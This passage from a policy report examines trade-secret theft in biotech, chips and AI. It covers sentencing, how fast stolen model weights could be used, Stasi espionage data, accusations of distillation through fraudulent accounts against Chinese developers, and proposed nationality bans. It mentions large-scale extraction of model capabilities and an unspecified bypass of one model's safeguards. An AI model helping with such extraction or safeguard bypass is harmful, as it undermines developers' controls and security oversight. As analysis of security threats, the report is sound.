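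Only Huang and Xiang were convicted of economic espionage, and both pleaded guilty, so prosecutors never had to prove the two men's intent to a jury. When Xiang was sentenced in 2022, there had been fewer than two dozen such convictions nationwide, an FBI official said in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage Conspiracy*. Renopharma received money from the Chinese government, but two of its founders, Yu Xue and Tao Li, pleaded guilty only to conspiring to steal trade secrets. In 2022 prosecutors described the third founder, Yan Mei, as a fugitive living in China.

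Talent programmes were an incentive in at least two of the cases. Zhou and Chen applied to several and received other Chinese government benefits. A senior official claimed in the Justice Department's *Hospital Researcher Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets* that such programmes "incentivize thievery". Yet the couple admitted stealing for personal gain and might have started the same business without a grant.

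Membership of a talent programme is weak evidence of theft. Such programmes will attract some experts who bring their employer's files, but many more who bring only what they know. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, had attracted about 7,000 people by 2017, according to a US Senate investigation, and very few of them have faced theft charges. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tougher screening, calls another scheme, Hundred Talents, a campaign intended to enable intellectual property theft. It cited a scientist's membership when it criticised the Justice Department for dropping a prosecution of Chinese researchers.

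### What the thefts achieved

A company that steals a drug candidate still has to test it, win approval and manufacture it. Roughly nine in ten candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, and a stolen candidate carries the same risk. Yu Xue and Tao Li helped set up Renopharma three and a half years before agents arrested them in January 2016. By then, the company had made no profit and had sold no product based on GSK's information.

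JHL got much further because it was making biosimilars, close copies of protein drugs already on sale, so it knew that the originals worked. Its version of Genentech's cancer drug Rituxan had reached Phase III, usually the last stage of trials before approval, when Genentech went to court to stop it. JHL had to destroy the related cell lines.

JHL Biotech's founders could raise money long before they had a drug to sell. The Justice Department's *Former CEO And COO Of JHL Biotech Charged With Conspiracy* summarises an indictment alleging that JHL's staff turned Genentech documents into about 90 procedures of their own, in some cases by pasting JHL's logo over Genentech's. In December 2016 the French drug maker Sanofi paid JHL $101 million, allegedly after JHL falsely assured Sanofi that it had not misappropriated anyone's intellectual property. JHL's value peaked at about $916 million and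 crashed after some of the allegations became public in 2019. Prosecutors put the saving from the copied procedures at only "thousands of dollars". The founders presumably benefited more from the time saved, since they could show investors and Sanofi faster progress than an honest start-up would have made.

Zhou and Chen could sell their product, a research kit, much sooner than a medicine because it did not need years of clinical trials. The couple based the kit on a method Zhou's laboratory had found for isolating exosomes from a single drop of blood. The method mattered for research on premature babies, who can spare very little blood.

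Seeds also let a thief skip much of the work, but how much depends on the crop. A stolen maize line can go straight into a breeding programme. Ventria's rice would have grown just as readily in China, but the growers would still have needed regulators' approval for any medicine they made and a cheap way to extract the proteins, which Ventria had also spent years developing.

### The value of a stolen drug

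American judges consult sentencing guidelines that recommend longer prison terms as the victim's loss rises. In the GSK case, both sides agreed that the actual loss was zero, since GSK still had its research and Renopharma had sold nothing based on it. Prosecutors relied on intended loss, the financial harm that a defendant purposely sought to inflict. Their economist put it at more than $1 billion, while the defence put it at nothing. The guidelines would have recommended life imprisonment if the court had used the prosecutors' figure, but without it they recommended 12 to 18 months for Yu Xue.

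In *United States v. Xue* (2020), the trial judge, Joel Slomsky of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, set the intended loss to GSK at zero. He explained that prosecutors had tried to prove what the information cost to develop and what it would sell for, but not that the defendants meant GSK to lose those amounts. He conceded that the outcome "may seem discomforting".

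The appeal court upheld the ruling in 2022. Chagares explained that a theft may expose the owner to a loss the thief did not intend. Prosecutors objected that on this reasoning no trade-secret thief would face a longer sentence for intended loss. The defence replied that a thief who published the secrets online or used them to compete directly with the owner might. The court softened one part of Slomsky's reasoning, holding that the gain a thief hoped for can sometimes help prove the loss he intended.

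The two sides also disagreed about whether Renopharma had tried to profit from GSK's work. Slomsky found that Renopharma had not used the secrets to develop competing products or attract investors, and he dismissed its financial projections as puffery. But when a jury convicted Gongda Xue in 2022, prosecutors again cited a projection that Renopharma could be worth as much as $10 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Swiss Scientist Convicted by Federal Jury of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets*. A founder's forecast is poor evidence of a secret's value, because founders write them to impress investors.

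An invented example shows how far apart honest estimates can be. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a drug candidate that has a 10% chance of working, and would earn $2 billion in profit if it did. A buyer might pay up to $200 million for it (10% of $2 billion). Now suppose a thief copies the research. If the drug works, the thief has a 5% chance of getting a rival version to market, which would take a fifth of the profit. The owner's expected loss is:

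0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × $2 billion = $2 million

The same secret therefore cost $100 million and would sell for $200 million, and its theft causes an expected loss of $2 million. The last figure is closest to the harm done, but it depends on guesses about the thief's abilities that a court can hardly check.

The value of what was stolen was also hard to establish in other cases. Ventria's chief executive said the company's backers had invested about $85 million, according to KMUW's *Chinese Scientist Convicted Of Helping Smuggle Kansas-Bred Rice* (2017), but that money funded the whole business, not just the stolen seeds. An appeal court ordered a new sentencing for Xiaorong You, a chemist convicted of stealing a manufacturer's secrets, because the trial judge had relied on speculative market estimates and confused the expected sales of her planned business with its profits, according to Justia's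 summary of *United States v. You* (2023).

The length of a prison sentence is therefore a poor measure of how valuable the secret was. Huang agreed that he had caused a loss of between $7 million and $20 million, and received a sentence nearly 11 times as long as Yu Xue's, although prosecutors valued what she took at more than $1 billion. Huang's espionage conviction explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* compared the sentence of a year and a day for JHL's former chief executive, in a case involving more than $101 million, with the ten months given to a Florida teacher who conspired to steal exam questions and owed $135,000 in restitution.

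Victims may recover very little. *Trade secret theft results in loss of US citizenship* (Serebrov, 2026) reports that Zhou and Chen had to pay $2.6 million in restitution and lost their American citizenship in March 2026. GSK, however, received nothing. Fierce Pharma's *GlaxoSmithKline gets no payday from high-profile trade-secrets theft case* reports that Judge Slomsky even refused to make the defendants reimburse nearly $400,000 in legal costs, because the company's summary of its bills was too vague to show which work the government had requested. A company deciding whether to report a theft has to consider that it may pay its own lawyers for years and that the thief may serve only eight months.

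## How stolen AI secrets differ from stolen chip and drug secrets

Someone who steals a chip recipe still needs a factory, and someone who steals a drug candidate still needs clinical trials. Andrew Grotto, a cyber official in the Obama and Trump White Houses, told Axios in 2024 that "AI's different, it's code, and those innovations can be repurposed pretty rapidly." His point is mostly true of model weights but less true of training methods, so the table separates them. The table's times are rough estimates, except for CXMT's seven years, which come from South Korean prosecutors' account of how the company used Samsung's memory-chip recipe.

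| | AI: model weights | AI: training methods | Semiconductors | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the secret | Very large files | Code, research notes, failed experiments and memory | Process recipes, designs, equipment settings and memory | Research files, procedures, cell lines and seeds |
| Ease of carrying it out | Fits on a portable drive, but few employees may have access | A few methods are short enough to memorise | One engineer can copy a recipe, but running it takes a team | Files and seeds are easy to carry, but living cells need careful storage |
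| What else the thief needs | Dozens of AI chips | Thousands of AI chips, data and experienced researchers | A factory, specialised machines and experienced engineers | Trials, regulators' approval and a way to manufacture |
| Time to use | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Years (about seven for CXMT) | Years for a medicine, less for seeds or a research kit |
| Time until obsolete | Months | Months, or longer if no rival finds the method | A few years at the leading edge, but old processes can earn money for a decade | Often a decade or more |
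| Usual kind of insider | No proven case | Too few cases to say | Experienced engineer whom a rival recruits | Established scientist with a side business |

### How quickly a thief could use AI secrets

The size of the leading American models is secret, but Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, gives some idea of what a thief would need to run one. Its weights, which anyone can download, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 64 chips would cost about $1.7 million a year, which many companies and any government could afford. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but a military or an intelligence agency might need only one working copy.

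Some training methods are also easy to steal. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that some AI secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. He was arguing for more government help against espionage and gave no examples, but the claim is plausible. If a developer runs 200 experiments at $500,000 each and only one works, it has spent $100 million to learn something that a thief may be able to copy from a single page.

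Grotto's description fits Linwei Ding's case poorly, although Axios quoted him in an article about that case. Many of the documents Ding took from Google described hardware, which a thief would still have had to buy or build.

### Computing power and unwritten know-how

A stolen training method is of little use without the computing power to train a model. If a training run takes three months on 50,000 chips, a thief with 10,000 similar chips needs 15 months, by which time the model may be out of date. A method that halves the computing required would cut this to seven and a half months. Such a method saves the most time for a developer short of chips, so export controls on chips make secrets about efficient training more attractive to steal. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) repeated a United Nations figure that the United States has 75% of the world's top AI supercomputers and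 China 15%.

The thief may also lack know-how that nobody has written down. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from plans alone. Before the First World War, Germany could match new British battleships within a few years. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite stealing data about them, because engineers learn much of what they know by building and testing earlier aircraft.

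Training a large model also depends on experience. Researchers learn to recognise when a run is going wrong, which data to discard, and which results from small experiments will hold for a larger model. But the comparison with fighters is limited, because a software team can copy a program perfectly and test a change in minutes, while a jet-engine maker has to make new parts and wait for them to wear out. AI can also help adapt stolen code.

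Chinese developers already have much of this experience, because they train models only months behind the best American ones. A lack of unwritten know-how would hinder a country with no such developers far more, although that country could still run stolen weights.

### How long the secrets stay valuable

OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and let anyone download the weights, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). A rival that stole OpenAI's method on the day of the announcement would have led everyone who waited for R1 by at most four months.

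More recent measurements give similar gaps. In September 2026, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about 4.4 months, Tom's Hardware reported. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the research group Epoch AI also estimates about four months. The engineer Sebastian Raschka found that open-weight models mostly trail by two to six months when they come out, according to a summary in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

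A thief gains from a secret only between the day he can use it and the day he would have had equivalent knowledge anyway:

useful months = months until the thief would have had it anyway − months needed to use it

A developer that is four months behind gains three and a half months if it steals a new model's weights and has them running in two weeks. If it steals a training method and needs three months to train a model with it, it gains one month. A chip maker that needs seven years to use a stolen recipe, but would have needed ten to develop its own, gains three years. The ten years are invented, but the example shows that a secret can take longer to use and still be worth more. Grotto was right that AI thieves can move quickly, but they also have to, because they gain nothing if they would have caught up on their own by the time they can use the secret.

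A thief can gain more time by stealing an AI model before its release. If the developer tests a finished model internally for three months, a thief who takes it at the start of testing gains six and a half months instead of three and a half. Some methods may also stay secret for longer than four months because no competitor finds them. The measured gap is between whole models, so it is weak evidence of how long any one method stays secret.

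Because AI secrets become outdated quickly, an insider who stays and keeps supplying new ones is worth much more than one who copies a single set of files and leaves. A foreign intelligence service therefore has more reason to plant or recruit someone at an AI developer than at a company whose secrets last for years.

Some statistical evidence suggests that theft does less damage where technology moves fast. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) examines 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against American companies, including insider theft and hacking. Semiconductors were the most frequent target. In the five years after a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% compared with other firms in the same industry. The 38 failed attempts had no such effect.

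Revenue fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that a theft matters less where newer technology would soon have replaced what was stolen. AI developers spend heavily on research, so by this reasoning a single theft should do them less lasting harm. But the financial findings cover only detected and reported thefts from publicly listed companies and their subsidiaries, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

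Kao and Tadepalli also found no net rise in Chinese exports in the targeted industries, even though China was the alleged beneficiary in about four-fifths of the cases. American exports in those industries fell by 60% over a decade. Theft alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large fall, particularly if Chinese exporters gained nothing, so other changes in those industries may explain part of it.

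### What East Germany gained from spying

East Germany's records give a better idea of what a country gains from stolen technology, because they include thefts that nobody detected at the time. The Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants in the West. Many were engineers or other mid-level employees, and half of them supplied four items or fewer.

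Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched 151,627 of these items to 16 industries. They then compared the flow of information with each industry's total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier version of the study, sets out the method. In simplified form, it estimates:

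change in the productivity gap over three years = β × (items received ÷ industry output) + other factors

The gap is how far West German productivity exceeded East German productivity, so a negative β means spying narrowed it. The other factors include patent applications, the initial gap, and anything that affected all industries in a given year or stayed constant within an industry. In the 2017 version, β is −0.049, so a one-standard-deviation increase in the information received, or about 1.4 items per €1 million of output, narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points. In the published version, the effect is 7.3 points, according to ITIF (2022), an American technology think tank.

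Glitz and Meyersson concluded in 2020 that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. According to the 2017 version of their paper, East German productivity in 1989 was still only about 35% of West Germany's. The 2020 estimate implies that it would have been about 30% without the spying.

The Stasi may have concentrated on industries that would have caught up with West Germany anyway. To test this, the 2017 version of the study estimated the effect using only the variation from informants already active in 1970, and then using only the variation from informants who stopped reporting. Both estimates were larger than the main one. The study also looked at 18 other developed countries, which should not have benefited from East German spying, and found no sign that it helped them catch up with West Germany. The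 data cover only 16 industries, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence that spying had an effect is good.

Most of the gain came from relatively few items. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. But items it rated low also seemed to help more than those it rated average, so its ratings were not entirely reliable.

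Spying also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. In the 2017 version's simulations, this loss cancelled roughly a quarter of the benefit. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the whole programme a failure because the secrecy around stolen technology hampered East German scientists. Glitz and Meyersson's figures suggest that it still raised productivity overall.

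Stealing has limits in a fast-moving field, as East Germany found in computing and electronics, the Stasi's favourite target. The Stasi obtained some 100,000 items on this industry, yet West Germany's productivity lead in it grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. Without espionage, the lead would have reached an estimated 562%. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics and electronics company, asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants supplied both in 1988, but by then Western and Japanese companies were selling such chips in large numbers. East Germany made prototypes but never mass-produced the chip.

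Stolen information helped East Germany most where its productivity was already close to West Germany's. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap, each stolen item had about 12 times the effect it had in the quarter with the largest gap, where the effect was not statistically significant. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017) noted that the Soviet Union often struggled to absorb stolen technology, which ended up in technical dead ends. By this logic, China, which already has strong AI developers, can make much better use of an American training method than a country whose engineers have never trained a large model.

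However, a country close to the frontier would have found many of the same methods soon on its own. The East German results measure the gain per item, but give little evidence of how long that gain lasts when several competent developers are working on the same problem. China's AI developers compete with one another, while East Germany's state enterprises faced little competition, so stolen methods might displace less original research in China. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists further differences, including East Germany's planned economy, the Western trade embargo and changes in how spies work. American export controls on chips make the embargo a closer comparison than it might have seemed a decade ago.

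### Papers, open models, hiring and hacking

A competitor can obtain much of what an AI developer knows without an insider. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most leading language models, in 2017. DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained R1. American developers now publish much less about their best models, which makes the remaining secrets more valuable, but their rivals need fewer of them than a newcomer would.

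Open-weight models also reduce what a thief can gain. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* called it only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that stole one of those models would gain only the difference in capability between it and a model anyone can download for free. That difference could still matter in fields such as cyber-attacks, where it might determine whether an attack works.

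Hiring is the best lawful way to get unwritten know-how. Unlike stolen documents, a researcher who changes employer can explain why a method works and help when it fails. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Chinese companies also recruit from American developers, but few people have the right experience.

A foreign intelligence service can also get AI research by paying for it. According to The Korea Daily, Britain's security service MI5 said in September 2026 that a China-linked institution had funded academic work on AI and cyber-security in Britain and quietly passed the results to Chinese intelligence. More than 100 researchers may have been involved without knowing it.

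Hackers in another country can steal weights or documents without recruiting anyone, which avoids the risk that a recruit will confess. But they may not know which of several thousand files matters, or that the team abandoned a method described in one of them last month. An insider can tell them, so developers cannot treat hacking and insider theft as entirely separate threats.

### Distillation

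Distillation, the method that drew the most accusations in 2026, requires no access to a developer's internal systems. It means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to distil theirs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a House committee in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. DeepSeek had not publicly responded to OpenAI when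 *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported both accusations.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June it blamed Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September it accused seven Chinese developers. The table gives its February and September figures, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

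| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million (June and July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

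At an hour per answer, a person would need about 75,000 years of full-time work to write 151 million answers. This makes distillation attractive even to a company that could train a model without it. But the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned. Infobae reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so part of the traffic served customers, whether or not the companies also trained on the answers.

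NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further than Anthropic, accusing six companies of making distillation the core of how they develop AI, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong. Most of the listed models also did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1, although later updates to R1 and V3 may explain some of the discrepancy.

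EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. To do so, they would have to know how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Widespread copying could explain the short gap between American and Chinese models, but so could competent researchers working on the same problems.

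China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Austin Horng-En Wang of RAND suggested that Anthropic may have published its February findings to strengthen the case against selling more chips to China. Anthropic argues that distilling on this scale takes advanced chips, and it has long supported export controls. That is a reason to read its conclusions carefully, but hardly a reason to think it invented the accounts. American developers also face accusations of training their own models on other people's work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing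 their data* noted.

A company is harder to punish for distillation than for receiving stolen files. The developer knowingly gave the model's answers to someone it took for a customer, so they are difficult to describe as secrets, even if the customer lied and broke the terms of service. American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

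Distillation probably makes insiders less necessary for copying what a released model can do. But rivals cannot distill an unreleased model, and distillation reveals little about how a model was trained. An insider may have access to both unreleased models and training methods. If developers succeed in blocking distillation, as Anthropic is trying to do, rivals will have more reason to recruit the developers' employees.

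### Gregory Allen's forecast

Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who worked on AI policy, told Axios in March 2024 that he expected the next five years in AI to resemble the previous five in semiconductors. Just over halfway through that period, his prediction has been partly right.

AI has become a central target of suspected Chinese espionage, alongside chips, according to a Korea Daily article that drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. As in the chip industry, the American government has responded to alleged thefts of AI technology with prosecutions and sanctions, and AI developers have sued departing employees and one another.

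Much less is publicly documented about insider theft at AI developers than at semiconductor firms. No court has found that an AI developer recruited a rival's staff to copy the rival's product, as prosecutors say the chipmaker CXMT did. Judges have overturned or dismissed the broadest claims in the AI cases so far. The largest alleged extraction of AI capabilities used fraudulent accounts, a method with no close equivalent in the chip industry.

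Allen's forecast was also too vague to test strictly. He did not say how many thefts he expected or whether insiders would commit them, and in the same interview he spoke of companies being "hacked and exploited". If he meant only that AI developers would face persistent attempts to take their technology, he was right well before the five years ended.

AI may also lack a case like CXMT's because such cases take years to emerge. Samsung's recipe was allegedly stolen in 2016, but prosecutors did not charge the first former Samsung manager until January 2024. If AI cases take as long, some thefts from 2026 will not become public until 2034, when the stolen models will be obsolete.

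## The dispute over restricting staff by nationality

Some American politicians and campaigners want to keep citizens of certain countries, especially China, away from advanced AI work. They argue that some states can compel their citizens to spy, that AI developers employ many of those citizens, and that a developer cannot tell which of them are under pressure. They conclude that access to the most valuable secrets should depend on nationality.

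### Who wants restrictions

The fullest version of this argument concerns government laboratories. In January 2026 Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, they wrote that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the Energy Department could not properly vet so many applicants. About 3,200 Chinese citizens, not counting permanent residents, were cleared to work at the laboratories in fiscal year 2024.

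According to a private intelligence firm cited by MeriTalk, 162 Chinese nationals who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory moved to Chinese universities and institutes between 1987 and 2021. Taking a job in one's home country is not theft, and the total averages about five people a year.

Han reports in *US should consider barring Chinese citizens from its national labs, Senate hears* that Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department official who later became deputy commerce secretary, proposed a default ban with exceptions. A House bill introduced in August 2026 would stop the laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals, but AIP's science-policy tracker lists no co-sponsors (*Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026*, 2026). A milder Senate proposal exempted permanent residents and allowed waivers (Ambrose, *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of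 China and Russia*, 2024).

Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI developers a security vulnerability, Mint reported. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has warned that foreign staff could reveal a developer's research and partners without stealing a model, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Splice Today's opinion article *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* complained that AI work has no equivalent of a security clearance, and that Beijing would never let an American lead model training at a top Chinese developer. Beijing probably would not, but the United States, unlike China, does not train most of its own AI researchers.

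The US government came closest to restricting developers' staff in June 2026. Officials had considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the ban out of an executive order that month, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included Anthropic's own employees, although the company understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards (*Anthropic's Statement on the US government directive to suspend access (2026)*).

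Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June, a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos rule. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls four days later. The department had shown that it could cut off a developer's foreign staff from its models overnight without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

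### How many people a ban would affect

AI developers do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so most estimates use the country of a researcher's first degree and count people who present papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 were of Chinese origin and 37% of American origin, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. In 2019 the shares were 27% and 31%. The Economist repeated the analysis with 600 papers from the December 2025 conference and put both shares at about 35%.

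These figures cover NeurIPS authors, many of whom are academics, although Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reported them as shares of developers' employees. Commercial developers also publish little of their best work. The Economist also examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. By contrast, a leaked list of researchers at Meta's new superintelligence laboratory described half as being from China. A ban would therefore probably do the most damage in research teams, which also know the most valuable secrets.

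The country where researchers earned their first degree is also a poor guide to their citizenship, because many who studied in China have since become Americans or permanent residents. A ban on all foreigners would exclude far more people than one on Chinese citizens. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded in the United States, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025).

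Most of the established Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. But even a few departures can matter. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot.

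### Passports and pressure

Beijing's hold over an engineer in California depends mostly on relatives, travel or money, and citizenship is only a rough guide to these. China does not recognise dual nationality, so an engineer who becomes an American normally loses Chinese citizenship and the legal duty that comes with it. But if the engineer's mother still lives in Chengdu, officials can threaten her as easily as before. Yuanjun Tang, the former dissident accused of informing for Chinese intelligence, was a naturalised American with an ailing family in China.

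A citizenship rule also misses people who would spy without being threatened. Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, who spied for Cuba for many years, were American citizens from birth. The table shows whether three possible rules would have excluded four people accused or convicted in corporate cases.

| Person | Status | Ban on Chinese citizens | Ban on all non-citizens | Ban on non-citizens, except permanent residents |
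|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding (Google), convicted of theft | Chinese citizen, permanent resident | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan (OpenAI), charged with trying to record conversations; denies it | Saudi citizen, permanent resident | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Ahmad Abouammo (Twitter), convicted as a Saudi agent | American citizen | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Xiaoqing Zheng (General Electric), convicted of conspiring to commit economic espionage for China | American citizen of Chinese descent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

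Exempting permanent residents makes a ban easier to live with, but it would have let in all four.

A nationality ban can be worth having even if it misses some thieves. Supporters are right that a company can rarely tell which employees are under pressure, but a ban avoids that problem only by excluding honest employees too.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, including 500 Chinese citizens, and that each Chinese citizen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing secrets in a given year, five times the rate for everyone else. The developer can expect 0.5 thefts a year among the 500 and 0.9 among the other 4,500. If it replaced all 500 with equally skilled people who pose the same risk as the other staff, the total would fall from 1.4 to 1.0. It would exclude 500 people to prevent 0.4 thefts a year, or 1,250 people for each theft prevented annually.

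If Chinese citizens were 20 times as likely to steal as their colleagues, the ban would prevent 1.9 thefts a year and exclude about 263 people for each theft prevented. All these rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for AI developers. Known thefts often benefit China, but that doesn't show how often Chinese citizens steal, because Americans also steal for China. The calculation also assumes that the developer can find 500 equally good replacements, which is probably impossible in AI research.

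### What American law allows

A developer that adopted such a ban on its own would probably break the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that the act does not forbid employers from requiring American citizenship, unless the requirement has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

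The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss staff, but this protection covers only citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. Because it excludes engineers on temporary work visas, a developer that turned away all temporary visa holders might stay within federal law. A developer that rejected Chinese visa holders but accepted French ones would risk a claim of national-origin discrimination. Rejecting Chinese-born Americans because of their birthplace would be clearly illegal.

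Both acts make exceptions for certain government requirements. The government could therefore impose restrictions that a company could not lawfully choose for itself, and it already does so through export law. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

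Just Security explains that exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A company must apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. The separate rules for weapons data are stricter, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. AI complicates these controls because a model can generate controlled information on demand. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive restricted data that nobody had stored in a file.

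The deemed-export rules do not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum, and employers who overlook this can face legal action. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that it had used export rules to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens. The Justice Department sued SpaceX the same year for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

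Classified work already requires a security clearance, which normally only US citizens can hold. The Defense Department's security agency nevertheless approved Anthropic for top-secret projects after an 18-month review, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company can thus reserve some projects for citizens and still employ foreigners on the rest.

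### The China Initiative

The United States recently ran a security programme organised around one country. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and related threats. It never clearly defined which cases belonged to the initiative, so MIT Technology Review compiled its own list. By December 2021 it had counted 77 cases against 148 people, about 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers economic espionage and trade-secret theft.

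Courts had convicted roughly a quarter of the defendants by then. Many of the other cases were still pending, and some defendants were abroad, beyond prosecutors' reach.

The worst failures involved academics charged with hiding Chinese ties on grant applications and other forms, not with stealing secrets. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, after a jury deadlocked. In Kansas, jurors convicted the chemist Franklin Tao on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

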